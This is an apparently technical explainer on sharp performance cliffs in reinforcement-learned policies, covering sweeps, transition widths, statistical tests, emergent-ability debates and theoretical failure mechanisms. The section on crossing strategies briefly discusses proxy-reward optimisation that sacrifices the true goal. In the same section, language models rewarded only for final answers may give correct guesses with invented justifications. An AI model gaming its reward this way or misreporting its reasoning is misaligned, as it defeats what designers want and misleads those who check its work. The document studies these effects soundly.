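# Sharp performance cliffs in learned policies and how to map them

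## What a performance cliff is and how to measure one

A performance cliff is a steep fall in a learned policy's performance after a small change in its training or operating conditions. A policy is the rule that an agent, such as a robot or a program that carries out tasks on a computer, uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Policies are often learned through reinforcement learning, in which a neural network acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that later actions earn more. The resulting policy may work well over a wide range of conditions, but nobody knows in advance exactly where that range ends. An operator can notice a gradual decline before it becomes serious, but tests run just short of a cliff still show excellent performance.

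This section uses the example of a four-legged robot walking on increasingly slippery floors. A floor's friction coefficient is the maximum sideways force a foot can exert before it slips, divided by the force pressing the foot down. A dry, rough floor might have a coefficient of 0.8 and a wet, polished one 0.3. Friction is an environment parameter, a property of the world that can vary while the policy stays fixed. An episode is one attempt at the task, here perhaps 20 seconds of walking, or less if the robot falls. The return is the total reward the robot collects in an episode, and the success rate is the share of episodes without a fall.

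Training hyperparameters are settings that engineers fix before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the network size and the mix of training data. Changing any of them produces a different policy. So does changing the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator and so determines the network's initial weights and the order of its experience.

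### Retraining at each setting, or testing one frozen policy

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well its robot performs as floors get more slippery. It can train a new policy at each friction value and test each one at the value it was trained on, or it can train one policy, freeze the weights, and test it at every value. People confuse these experiments because both produce a plot of success against friction.

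*Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (2024) includes a small retraining experiment. The paper's simulations normally used a friction coefficient of 0.6, and extra training runs at 0.3 and 0.8 also gave good results. The learning method can therefore cope with a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, but the experiment did not test whether a policy trained at 0.6 would stay upright on that floor.

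*DiffContact* (2026) tested a frozen policy that had been trained in simulation on friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.0. The policy controlled a 45-kilogram quadruped as it trotted over a real surface coated with boric acid, where the measured coefficient was about 0.25. The robot slipped and tilted, then recovered and kept walking. The policy could therefore handle at least one surface well outside its training range, but a single test condition cannot show the friction value at which the robot would begin to fall regularly.

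Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, ran two separate experiments on a simulated quadruped. In the first, they pushed frozen policies in six directions at ten strengths, with 100 episodes for each of the 60 combinations. In the second, to learn what each part of the controller contributed, they trained five more policies from scratch, each with one group of actions held at a neutral value, and tested them on the same grid. If they had instead disabled those actions in a trained policy, the score would have reflected both the value of the actions and the policy's lack of practice without them.

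A cliff in the frozen-policy plot shows where this policy stops performing well, which is what someone about to deploy it needs to know. A cliff in the retraining plot shows where training stopped finding a good policy. The task may have become physically impossible at that point, or the algorithm may just have gotten stuck.

### Where the boundary lies and how wide it is

A response curve is a plot of performance against one varied parameter. A sweep is an evaluation at planned parameter values, usually a grid. The failure boundary is the set of values at which the success rate crosses a stated level, usually 50%. It is a point when one parameter varies and normally a line when two do, such as friction and slope. The operating envelope is the region in which the policy meets its performance requirement. The safety margin is the distance an operator keeps between the planned conditions and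 the estimated boundary.

The position of the boundary is only half the description. The other half is the transition width, the change in the parameter over which success falls from 90% to 10%. For a common S-shaped curve, the logistic, it has a simple form. Let m be the friction at which success is 50%, and let w set the scale of the curve:

p(μ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ − m)/w))

Solving for friction gives μ = m + w ln(p/(1 − p)). Friction is therefore m + w ln 9 at 90% success and m − w ln 9 at 10% success, a difference of 2w ln 9, or about 4.4w.

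Take two policies that both reach 50% at a friction of 0.30. Policy A has w = 0.01 and a transition width of 0.044. Policy B has w = 0.05 and a width of 0.22.

| Friction | Success of A | Success of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.35 | 99% | 73% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 27% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 12% |

Policy A is better than B at every friction above 0.30. If 99% success is required, A can work down to a friction of about 0.35, and B only down to 0.53. But testing A at 0.35 gives no hint that the robot will fall nearly every time at 0.25, whereas B's 73% success rate at 0.35 is a clear warning. A steep boundary reduces the operating range only slightly when its position is known and the floor is predictable, but it is dangerous when either is uncertain.

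Real curves need not be logistic, and one policy can have curves of different shapes. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a walking policy tested in simulation on several kinds of terrain. It almost always succeeded on stairs with steps up to 0.2 metres high, the hardest in its training and close to the robot's mechanical limit. On randomly placed obstacles, its success rate fell steadily as difficulty increased. On slopes steeper than 25 degrees, the robots could not climb at all but could still slide down with moderate success.

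### Sharp compared with what

Whether a width of 0.044 is small depends on the scale used. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Cliff Diving* when they plotted reward while shifting the weights of trained policies. Any peak looks like a cliff if the axis scale is large enough, and like a plateau if it is small enough. They therefore defined a cliff as a fall of at least 50% in return within a normalised distance of 0.04 along the direction of training. To exclude noise, they also required the fall to cover at least a quarter of the whole range of returns in that plot. These thresholds are conventions, and Sullivan and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, but it fixes the scale before anyone looks at a particular curve.

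Two natural scales for judging the width of a deployed policy's performance drop are the range tested and the variation expected in use. If friction on a warehouse floor varies by 0.3 between dry and wet, policy A's drop width of 0.044 is about a seventh of that variation, and the policy has a cliff. In a laboratory where friction varies by no more than 0.005 either way, success falls only from 62% to 38% even on the steepest part of A's curve, so the same policy has a slope.

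The meaning of a cliff's width also depends on the type of axis. Engineers usually sweep a learning rate on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 0.001 to 0.01 is as long as the step from 0.01 to 0.1. A width on this axis is a ratio, so it isn't directly comparable to a width on a linear friction axis.

### A test for an abrupt drop

Sweeps produce success counts at separate settings, so a claim of abruptness needs some statistics. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, a study of language-model agents on tasks of rising difficulty, compared neighbouring settings on a grid. Their null hypothesis is that the true success rate drops by at most 30 percentage points from one setting to the next. They reject it, and speak of a cliff, only at a significance level of 0.01. The statistic is a score test that Miettinen and Nurminen published in 1985:

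T = (p̂₁ − p̂₂ − 0.30) / √( p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/n₁ + p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)/n₂ )

Here p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the observed success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of episodes. p̃₁ and p̃₂ are the rates that best fit the data if the true drop is exactly 30 points. At the 0.01 level, T must exceed about 2.33.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 95 of 100 episodes at a friction of 0.35 and in 50 of 100 at 0.30, an observed drop of 45 points. The best-fitting pair of rates 30 points apart is about 0.912 and 0.612, which makes the denominator 0.056 and T = 0.15/0.056, or about 2.7. This is high enough to classify the drop as a cliff. With 55 successes at 0.30, the observed drop is 40 points, but T falls to 1.8, which is too low to reject the null hypothesis. At 100 episodes per setting, the observed drop in a case like this one has to reach about 43 points before we can conclude that the true drop exceeds 30.

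### Grids that are too coarse or too fine

The test's main weakness is that its formula does not include the distance between the two settings. On a logistic curve, the largest possible drop between neighbours a distance h apart is tanh(h/4w). When the gradual policy B is swept in steps of 0.2, success falls by 76 points as the setting goes from 0.40 to 0.20, which wrongly counts as a cliff under the test. If the steep policy A is swept in steps of 0.01, no two neighbours differ by more than about 24 points, so even accurate measurements would wrongly show no cliff.

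By the same formula, a positive result implies a transition less than about 3.5 grid steps wide, if the true drop between neighbours exceeds 30 points and the curve is roughly logistic. Whether that is narrow depends on the step size. Song and Cai's main grid used state sizes (roughly, the number of things an agent must keep track of) of 5, 10, 20 and 40, and they needed a finer scan to place one model's critical size near 14.

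A grid can also miss a real failure. If a gait resonates with one spacing of floor tiles, the robot may fall only in a narrow band of spacings, and a sweep that tests no spacing within that band will show no failures. Banuş and colleagues estimated each 50% threshold by interpolating linearly between the grid points on either side of the first downward crossing. They also kept the full curves, because a curve may cross 50% again further on. Where survival never fell to 50% within the grid, they treated the threshold as lying somewhere beyond the largest push, since recording the last tested value as the boundary would have been a guess.

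### Too few episodes

With ten episodes per setting, chance alone can produce apparent cliffs. If a policy's true success rate is 70% at every setting, the probability that a given setting scores at least 30 percentage points below the one before it is about 11%, so a sweep over ten settings will show one such drop on average.

A formal test reduces this risk but can miss real drops. For example, if a policy succeeds in nine trials out of ten and then in four out of ten, the observed success rate falls by 50 percentage points, but T is only about 1.0. Making many comparisons raises the risk again, even with larger samples. Song and Cai checked that their main findings held after the standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

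The flat parts of the curve also need episodes. After 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate may still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The same limit applies to the true success rate after 100 failures, so a policy that seems to have failed completely may still succeed occasionally.

### Pass marks laid over smooth quantities

Most success rates come from a threshold. Banuş and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if, among other conditions, the robot's body rolled by more than 0.8 radians, so a roll of 0.81 was a failure but a roll of 0.79 by itself was not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, writes the reported rate as P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score and τ is the pass mark, and states that this rate can change sharply while the distribution of Z moves smoothly.

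Long tasks have a similar effect. Suppose an episode succeeds only if all 50 footsteps hold. If slips are independent, the success rate is the per-step reliability raised to the 50th power, so it falls from 90% to 10% when the chance of a slip on each step rises from just 0.2% to 4.5%.

The fullest debate over this effect has been about large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. These curves rise with model size instead of falling, and each size is a separate training run, but the measurement problem is the same. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. If a model gets each token right with probability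 p, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of roughly p to the power L, so a steady gain in p looks like a sudden jump in whole-answer accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. When they kept accuracy as the score but generated more test questions, the small models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues did not conclude that real jumps are impossible, and they noted that the best metric may depend on what people want.

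Several replies have narrowed the claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pre-training loss, a model's average error at predicting text. On four of twelve tests, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues tried continuous scores on two of these four tests, and the threshold remained on both. Scores rise gradually after the threshold, so the transition is not narrow, but extrapolation from weaker models still fails because the curve has a corner there.

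The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objected to the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. The statistic divides the total rise in score by the typical change between successive model sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 85/10 = 8.5, which is below their threshold for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Smooth scoring does not guarantee predictability either. In a follow-up paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how multiple-choice scores are calculated from a model's raw probabilities. On one science test, the raw log-probability of the right answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of questions. The figure fell to about 40% once the calculation compared the right answer with the specific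 wrong ones on offer. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure of squared error in the probabilities, did not restore the lost predictability.

A pass mark can create an apparent cliff, and a smooth score removes some cliffs but not all. For a robot, the choice of score also depends on what the score is for. Roll angle is better for forecasting falls, but the decision to deploy should depend on the rate of falls, because a fall down a stairwell wrecks the robot however gradually its roll angle grew beforehand.

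### Averages that hide a split

Averaging error over many examples can hide sudden changes on individual ones. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the error on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs. The overall error fell smoothly, but the error on a single token typically stayed flat, dropped within a short stretch of training, and levelled off again. They fitted each drop with a logistic curve that had its own location and sharpness. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) likewise found sudden gains on groups of related examples that were not visible in a single averaged loss.

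Averaging can also make a jump seem to come without warning. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped test questions by difficulty and found that, over a range of model sizes, performance on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions. Overall performance stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise, and then it increased sharply.

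Averages over random seeds need the most care in retraining experiments. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that could do the longer sums and those that could not. As size increased, the most common result jumped abruptly, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. A researcher with one run per size would have seen either a cliff or a fairly straight line, depending on the seed.

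The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the pass mark with a continuous error score, so thresholding alone cannot explain them. They also found a real discontinuity where the successful cluster abruptly appeared, at a minimum size (three layers, when they varied depth) well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

So for the robot, an average success rate of 50% at some friction can mean that each policy falls half the time, or that half the policies never fall and the rest always do. Frozen policies have a milder form of this problem. If three policies have the steep curve of policy A but boundaries at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, each has a transition width of 0.044, while their average has a width of about 0.12. In the tests by Banuş and colleagues, three policies that differed only in seed had 50% thresholds between 3.95 and 4.26 metres per second for a leftward push. This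 modest spread produced a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points in survival at 4.0 metres per second, the largest on their grid. Plotting a separate curve for each seed distinguishes the steepness of a single policy's boundary from the uncertainty about where training will put it.

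## Theory: how a small change can cause sudden failure

A response curve can show that success collapses over a narrow range, but not why. Theory offers at least four mechanisms. A feedback loop can lose its stability, small risks can add up over a long task, training can switch from one strategy to another, and chaotic motion can magnify a tiny change in a policy's weights. These mechanisms should produce different curves and warning signs, so experiments can in principle tell them apart.

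### A feedback loop that reacts too late

Picture the robot following a straight line down a corridor. Let x be its sideways distance from the line. The policy steers back at a speed proportional to x, but the camera and the network take d seconds to respond, so the robot always acts on an old position:

x'(t) = −k x(t − d)

Here x'(t) is the sideways velocity and k is the gain, the strength of the correction. With k = 5 per second, a robot that was 10 centimetres off the line d seconds ago moves back at 50 centimetres per second.

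Without a delay, the offset shrinks to zero. A delay makes the robot overshoot, because it is still reacting to its earlier offset when it reaches the line. The robot is safe if each swing is smaller than the one before.

To find out when that happens, try a solution of the form x(t) = e^(λt). Substituting it into the equation gives λ = −k e^(−λd). The solutions λ are in general complex numbers, whose real part is the rate at which the swings grow and whose imaginary part is their frequency. At zero delay the only solution is λ = −k, which means decay. The solutions move continuously as d increases, so growth cannot begin until one of them has a real part of zero. Setting λ = iω and separating the real and imaginary parts gives two conditions:

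cos(ωd) = 0 and ω = k sin(ωd)

The smallest delay that satisfies both conditions has ωd = π/2 and ω = k, so disturbances die out only while kd is below π/2. For k = 5 per second, the critical delay is π/10, or about 0.314 seconds.

*An exact solution for a non-autonomous delay differential equation* (2024) gives the same condition and a formula for λ in terms of the Lambert W function, the inverse of z·e^z. For the corridor robot, the slowest-fading swing behaves as follows:

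| Delay (s) | Growth rate (per s) | Size of the swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.59 | halves every 0.44 s |
| 0.25 | −0.65 | halves every 1.1 s |
| 0.30 | −0.11 | halves every 6.3 s |
| 0.33 | +0.11 | doubles every 6.5 s |

Over a 20-second episode, a 10-centimetre swing shrinks to about 1 centimetre with a delay of 0.30 seconds, but with a delay of 0.33 seconds it grows to more than 80 centimetres, enough to hit the wall.

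The growth rate changes smoothly with the delay. The cliff appears because the size of a swing depends exponentially on the growth rate multiplied by time, so longer episodes make the cliff steeper. Near the critical delay, each extra 10 milliseconds adds about 0.07 per second to the growth rate. If the robot receives small nudges at the start, with the 90th percentile of nudge size ten times the 10th, and fails when a swing reaches the wall, success falls from 90% to 10% as the delay increases by about 16 milliseconds in a 20-second episode, or about 5 milliseconds in a 60-second one.

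A neural network's gain can vary, but near steady motion a smooth network responds to small offsets almost in proportion. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) notes that equations of this kind arise as linear approximations to many nonlinear models. An engineer could therefore test the mechanism by shifting the offset the policy observes, measuring the correction, and using the resulting gain k to predict the critical delay. If two training seeds produce gains of 5 and 6, their critical delays should be about 0.31 and 0.26 seconds.

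The theory also describes how the robot should move before it fails. Haskovec distinguishes a steady return to the line, when kd is at most 1/e (about 0.37), from oscillations that fade, when kd is between 1/e and π/2. With k = 5, swinging can start at a delay of 0.074 seconds, less than a quarter of the critical value. Some swinging is therefore normal, and the useful warning sign is how long it lasts. A straight line through the growth rates at delays of 0.25 and 0.30 seconds predicts a critical delay of 0.310 seconds, close to the true 0.314, even though the robot may still succeed in every episode at both settings.

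Two complications affect this forecast. A controller may blend readings of different ages. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that such a loop is stable whenever a loop with a single fixed delay of the same mean is stable, so the simple formula errs on the safe side. (The result concerns a fixed blend of readings, and a delay that fluctuates from moment to moment is a different problem.)

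Real corrections also have limits, since a robot can only move so fast. *Multiple slowly oscillating periodic solutions for x'(t) = f(x(t-1)) with negative feedback* (2015) gives conditions under which a nonlinear feedback loop has a sustained oscillation whether or not its rest state is stable. If such an oscillation attracts nearby motions, the robot can recover from small nudges but keep oscillating indefinitely after a large one, so tests with small nudges would overstate the safe range.

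### Small risks over a long task

A policy can also fail without any instability, because a long task gives it many chances to make a mistake. Let x be the height of the bumps on the robot's floor, and let the chance of a fall on any one step be (x/x₀)^m. Here x₀ is the height at which every step fails, and m describes how fast the risk rises. Doubling the height doubles the risk if m = 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 if m = 10. If falls on different steps are independent and the risk per step is small, the robot completes T steps with probability

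S = (1 − (x/x₀)^m)^T ≈ exp(−T(x/x₀)^m)

Success is 90% where T(x/x₀)^m = −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and 10% where T(x/x₀)^m = −ln 0.1 = 2.303. Dividing one equation by the other cancels both T and x₀:

x(10%) / x(90%) = 21.9^(1/m)

For m = 1, success falls from 90% to 10% when the bumps become about 22 times as high. For m = 10, it falls by the same amount when they become only 1.36 times as high. The table shows the effect of task length when x₀ is 100 millimetres.

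| m | Steps | Height at 90% success | At 50% | At 10% | Ratio of 10% to 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.11 mm | 0.69 mm | 2.3 mm | 21.9 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0011 mm | 0.0069 mm | 0.023 mm | 21.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 mm | 61 mm | 69 mm | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 32 mm | 38 mm | 43 mm | 1.36 |

With m = 10, a walk 100 times longer moves the boundary from 61 to 38 millimetres. The transition width shrinks in the same proportion, from 18 to 11 millimetres, so lengthening the task doesn't sharpen the transition in relative terms. The 50-footstep task described earlier fits this pattern. Its success rate falls from 90% to 10% as the slip chance rises by only about 4 percentage points, but this is a 22-fold increase.

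The exponential formula is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model the strength of brittle materials. A long bar is weaker than a short one because it is more likely to contain a bad flaw. The parameter m measures how consistent the strength is, and is about 10 for aluminium oxide, a common ceramic.

The ability to survive single mistakes can raise a policy's m. If the chance of a foot slipping is proportional to x, and the robot falls only when three feet slip independently on the same step, the risk of a fall grows roughly as x³, and the ratio drops from 22 to 2.8. This robustness moves the boundary outwards but also makes it steeper.

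The conclusion about task length depends on the risk following an exact power law. Suppose instead that each step brings a random jolt from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation x, and that the robot falls if a jolt exceeds a fixed limit in either direction. A given percentage increase in x then multiplies the risk per step by more when that risk is small, and longer tasks need a smaller risk per step for the same overall chance of success. Longer tasks therefore sharpen the boundary, though slowly. The ratio between the 10% and 90% points falls from 1.44 for 100 steps to 1.20 for 10,000.

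Researchers have tested the assumption of equal, independent risks most directly on language-model agents. Ord (2025) used it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* to explain data from the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by the time a human needs to do it. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each human-minute of work, its success rate declines exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. The longest task it can do with 80% success should be about 0.32 times (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) as long as the longest it can do with 50% success.

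METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the task lengths at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those at which they succeed 50% of the time. The constant-risk model predicts a ratio of about three, so success declines with task length even more gradually than that model implies.

One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, a view Ord adopted in 2026 after later analyses of the data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the curve cannot establish this explanation. If the risk per minute is constant within each task but differs between tasks, the easy tasks keep the average success rate up at long durations, and the combined curve falls more slowly than an exponential. A suitable mix of such tasks reproduces the fitted curve exactly whenever the 80% length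 is at most a quarter of the 50% length. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Zhao also tested whether a model is as likely to fail a given step in a short task as in a long one. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic, where each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

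So risk per step can depend on length, at least in this synthetic task. But extra length sharpens the boundary in x, in relative terms, only if it makes the risk more sensitive to x, as it does in the example with random jolts. If it multiplies the risk by the same factor at every x, the factor cancels out of the ratio just as T does.

### Two strategies whose scores cross

Training can also produce a jump when it chooses between two quite different ways of doing a task. Consider a delivery robot that can either walk or run. Its proxy reward, the reward it is trained on, is one point per metre covered each minute, minus a penalty c for each unit of energy. Walking covers 40 metres and uses 10 units, while running covers 60 metres and uses 30:

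Walking: 40 − 10c. Running: 60 − 30c.

The lines cross at c = 1, where both strategies earn 30 points. Below that value running is better, and above it walking is.

The true reward, which measures what the designers wanted, also depends on how many parcels arrive intact. Suppose 98% do when the robot walks and 70% when it runs. As c rises through the crossing, from 0.99 to 1.01, the best available proxy return falls only from 30.3 to 29.9, but the share of intact parcels jumps from 70% to 98%. Lowering the energy penalty from 1.01 to 0.99 would therefore break many more parcels but barely change the training curve.

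Xu (2025) proved a general version of this result in *The Policy Cliff*. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, which is below one. If every reward changes by at most ε, the value of the best policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ = 0.99. The optimal value is therefore continuous in the rewards. But the optimal policy can change abruptly, because when two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either one the only optimal choice.

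A small change in the environment can also change what the agent should do. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) describes an agent that can reach a room worth 10 points only by outrunning a treadmill. A small increase in the treadmill's speed makes no difference if the agent is much faster, but if the agent is only barely faster, the increase puts the room out of reach and the agent should do something else.

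Such a crossing changes which policy training should produce, so it matters mainly in retraining experiments. A frozen policy that always runs will keep running after walking becomes better. It can switch only if it observes the condition, or some effect of it, and has learned to respond.

Adding randomness to the choice removes the discontinuity. Under entropy regularisation, training rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. In the delivery example, if the robot makes a single choice between the strategies, the probability of running becomes

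P(run) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(20 − 20c)/τ))

where 20 − 20c is running's advantage in points and τ is the strength of the regularisation. This is the logistic curve again. P(run) falls from 90% to 10% over a range of about 0.22τ in c, so τ = 0.1 still gives an abrupt change and τ = 1 a gradual one. The price is that the robot sometimes picks the worse strategy. At c = 0.9 and τ = 1, it walks in 12% of episodes, although running would earn 2 more points. Xu proved that entropy regularisation restores continuity in general, with the same kind of loss.

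Xu used the theory to explain several failures of language models. When a model is rewarded only for correct final answers, sound reasoning and a correct guess with an invented justification earn the same reward, so a small extra reward can determine which strategy is optimal. The explanation is plausible, but the theorems concern optimal policies. A real training run may never find the better strategy, or may stay with the old one well after the new one becomes better, so measured strategy switches need separate evidence.

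### Chaotic motion and jagged returns

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to completely different motions. The Lyapunov exponent λ, a growth rate like the λ in the delay equation, measures how quickly they separate. A small initial distance δ grows to roughly δe^(λt) after time t. With λ = 0.5 per step, a difference of one millionth becomes a difference of about one after 28 steps. The separation then stops growing, because the system can only move within a limited region.

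*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) applies this idea to the weights of a policy. A small change δ in the weights changes the agent's actions slightly, and chaotic dynamics magnify the difference at every step. Discounting counteracts this by weighting a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The change in return depends on which effect is stronger.

If λ is less than −ln γ, discounting wins. The contributions from later steps shrink, and the change in return is at most proportional to δ. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the contributions grow until the two motions have fully separated, after about t* = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on the rewards may have nothing in common, and only discounting limits the difference. Its size is roughly

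γ^(t*) = δ^α, where α = −ln γ/λ

Because α is below one, shrinking a weight change reduces the bound on the change in return less than proportionally. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, α is about 0.02, so making the weight change 1,000 times smaller reduces the bound by only 13%. A plot of return against weights can then be a fractal, with jagged detail at every magnification and no slope for a training algorithm to follow. This can happen even when the environment and policy are both deterministic, so averaging over repeated runs would not remove the jaggedness.

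The smallest example has a single weight θ. The state follows the logistic map, s(t+1) = θs(t)(1 − s(t)), which is chaotic for many values of θ between about 3.6 and 4. Starting from s = 0.9, Wang, Herbert and Gao plotted the total cost for θ from 3.3 to 3.9. The curve became more jagged as the discount factor rose, and at high discount factors it fluctuated sharply within a very small interval of θ.

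They also devised a test for policies with many weights. The test adds random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights and measures the variance of the return. On a smooth landscape the variance should shrink as σ², so a log-log plot of variance against σ should have a slope of about 2. A slope well below 2 indicates roughness. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the slope was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the estimated α was only 0.43 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the return along the tested direction was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 and extremely jagged at γ = 0.99.

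The theorem is a worst-case bound, so a large λ makes a fractal landscape possible but not certain. For example, if every state has the same cost, the return is smooth however chaotic the motion is. The return is also smooth whenever episodes have a finite length and the dynamics are differentiable, but its slope can still grow roughly as e^(λT) with episode length T. At λ = 0.5, a 100-step episode allows slopes of around 10²¹, which no experiment could distinguish from a discontinuity.

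Reinforcement learning can work on these robots even if such landscapes are common. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) attributes this to the random noise that training usually adds to the actions. With this noise, the algorithm optimizes an average over nearby actions, which is smooth even if the underlying landscape is not. The averaging removes fine detail but keeps the broad shape. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the height of a ripple of wavelength L is multiplied by exp(−2π²σ²/L²). When σ is 0.05, a ripple 0.1 wide loses more than 99% of its height and a ripple 1 wide loses only 5%.

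Smoothing also changes the problem, and it can erase a good solution that occupies a very small region. Wang, Herbert and Gao showed this with a simulated quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane. Its two propellers must push equally hard to keep it level, so even slightly different policy weights make it flip. When they started training at the optimal policy, performance dropped after one round of updates and never recovered. The quadrotor's dynamics are not chaotic, so a narrow spike in the landscape was enough to make training fail.

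The noise must therefore be neither too small nor too large. When Wang, Herbert and Gao trained the hopper to stand, using five seeds per setting, training was stable with noise standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.005 the landscape remained too rough, and at 5 the noise hid the useful detail.

Operators of robots often want deterministic actions, and turning off the noise removes the smoothing. The outcome depends on where training has taken the policy. The hopper's landscape was jagged around its initial weights, but it was smooth around the weights reached after 100 rounds of training with σ = 0.05, even when the plot used noise-free actions. Learning to stand had brought the robot into a stable regime. A fractal landscape early in training is thus poor evidence that the finished policy is fragile. (Fractal boundaries can also appear between training settings that succeed and settings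 that fail, which is a separate phenomenon.)

### Warning signs, seeds and reversibility

The four mechanisms would give different results when someone tests below the boundary, trains several seeds, and then reverses the change that caused the failure.

| Mechanism | Warning before failure | Differences between seeds | Effect of reversing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Swings take longer to fade | Boundary moves with the policy's gain | Recovery, unless a large oscillation sustains itself |
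| Accumulated risk | Rare failures rise as a power of x | Modest shifts in x₀ or m | Immediate recovery in new episodes |
| Strategy switch | The two best strategies earn nearly equal proxy returns | Two separate groups near the crossing | The best strategy switches back, but continued training may not |
| Chaotic dynamics | Return is erratic under tiny weight changes | Large, irregular differences | Only exactly the same weights restore the same return |

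Some of these warnings do not appear in the success rate. A robot with a delay of 0.30 seconds may complete every episode, so an operator would have to record how its swings fade to see the warning. Near a strategy switch, the proxy return looks normal because the competing strategies have almost the same return. To detect the switch coming, an engineer would have to know that the other strategy exists and estimate its return separately.

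Accumulated risk shows up as failures, but perhaps too rarely to notice. At half the bump height that gives 50% success, a policy with m = 1 fails in 29% of episodes. With m = 10, it fails in about one episode in 1,500, so 100 trials would probably include no failures.

An especially useful test for a strategy switch is to raise the energy penalty slowly while training continues, then lower it again. If the robot starts walking at c = 1.1 and resumes running only at c = 0.9, the outcome depends on the policy's history as well as the current reward. Fresh training runs at c = 1 should show the same dependence, with some seeds learning to walk and others to run. Accumulated risk alone would not be expected to cause either effect.

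These formulas alone can't locate the boundary of a particular policy. Quantities such as k, m, x₀ and λ must be measured, and a measurement made under one set of conditions may not hold under another. Several mechanisms can also act together. For example, a longer delay might leave the robot stable but wobbling, which would raise its risk of falling on every step.

The list is also incomplete. A neural network can respond arbitrarily badly to observations unlike its training data, and no general law determines how far from that data failures begin. If a policy confuses a reflective floor with a hole, its failure boundary depends on what the network happened to learn about reflections. The theory can suggest what to record and how performance might change between test points, but finding the boundary requires experiments on the policy itself.

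## Experiments that vary the training settings

Researchers map how training depends on its settings by training the same network many times, changing one or two settings between runs, and recording which runs succeed. At the border between success and failure, the share of successful runs could fall gradually, or a clean line could separate the successes from the failures. The two outcomes could also be mixed together however closely one looks. The most detailed maps so far show this mixing, but they describe small networks learning from fixed data rather than agents.

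### Fractal boundaries in small supervised networks

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, studied supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce given answers to given inputs. His network had one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 weights in total, and usually trained on 272 random examples. He gave each of the network's two layers of weights its own learning rate and tried every combination on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. Each image of the grid took about 17 million training runs, usually of 500 steps, all with the same data and initial weights.

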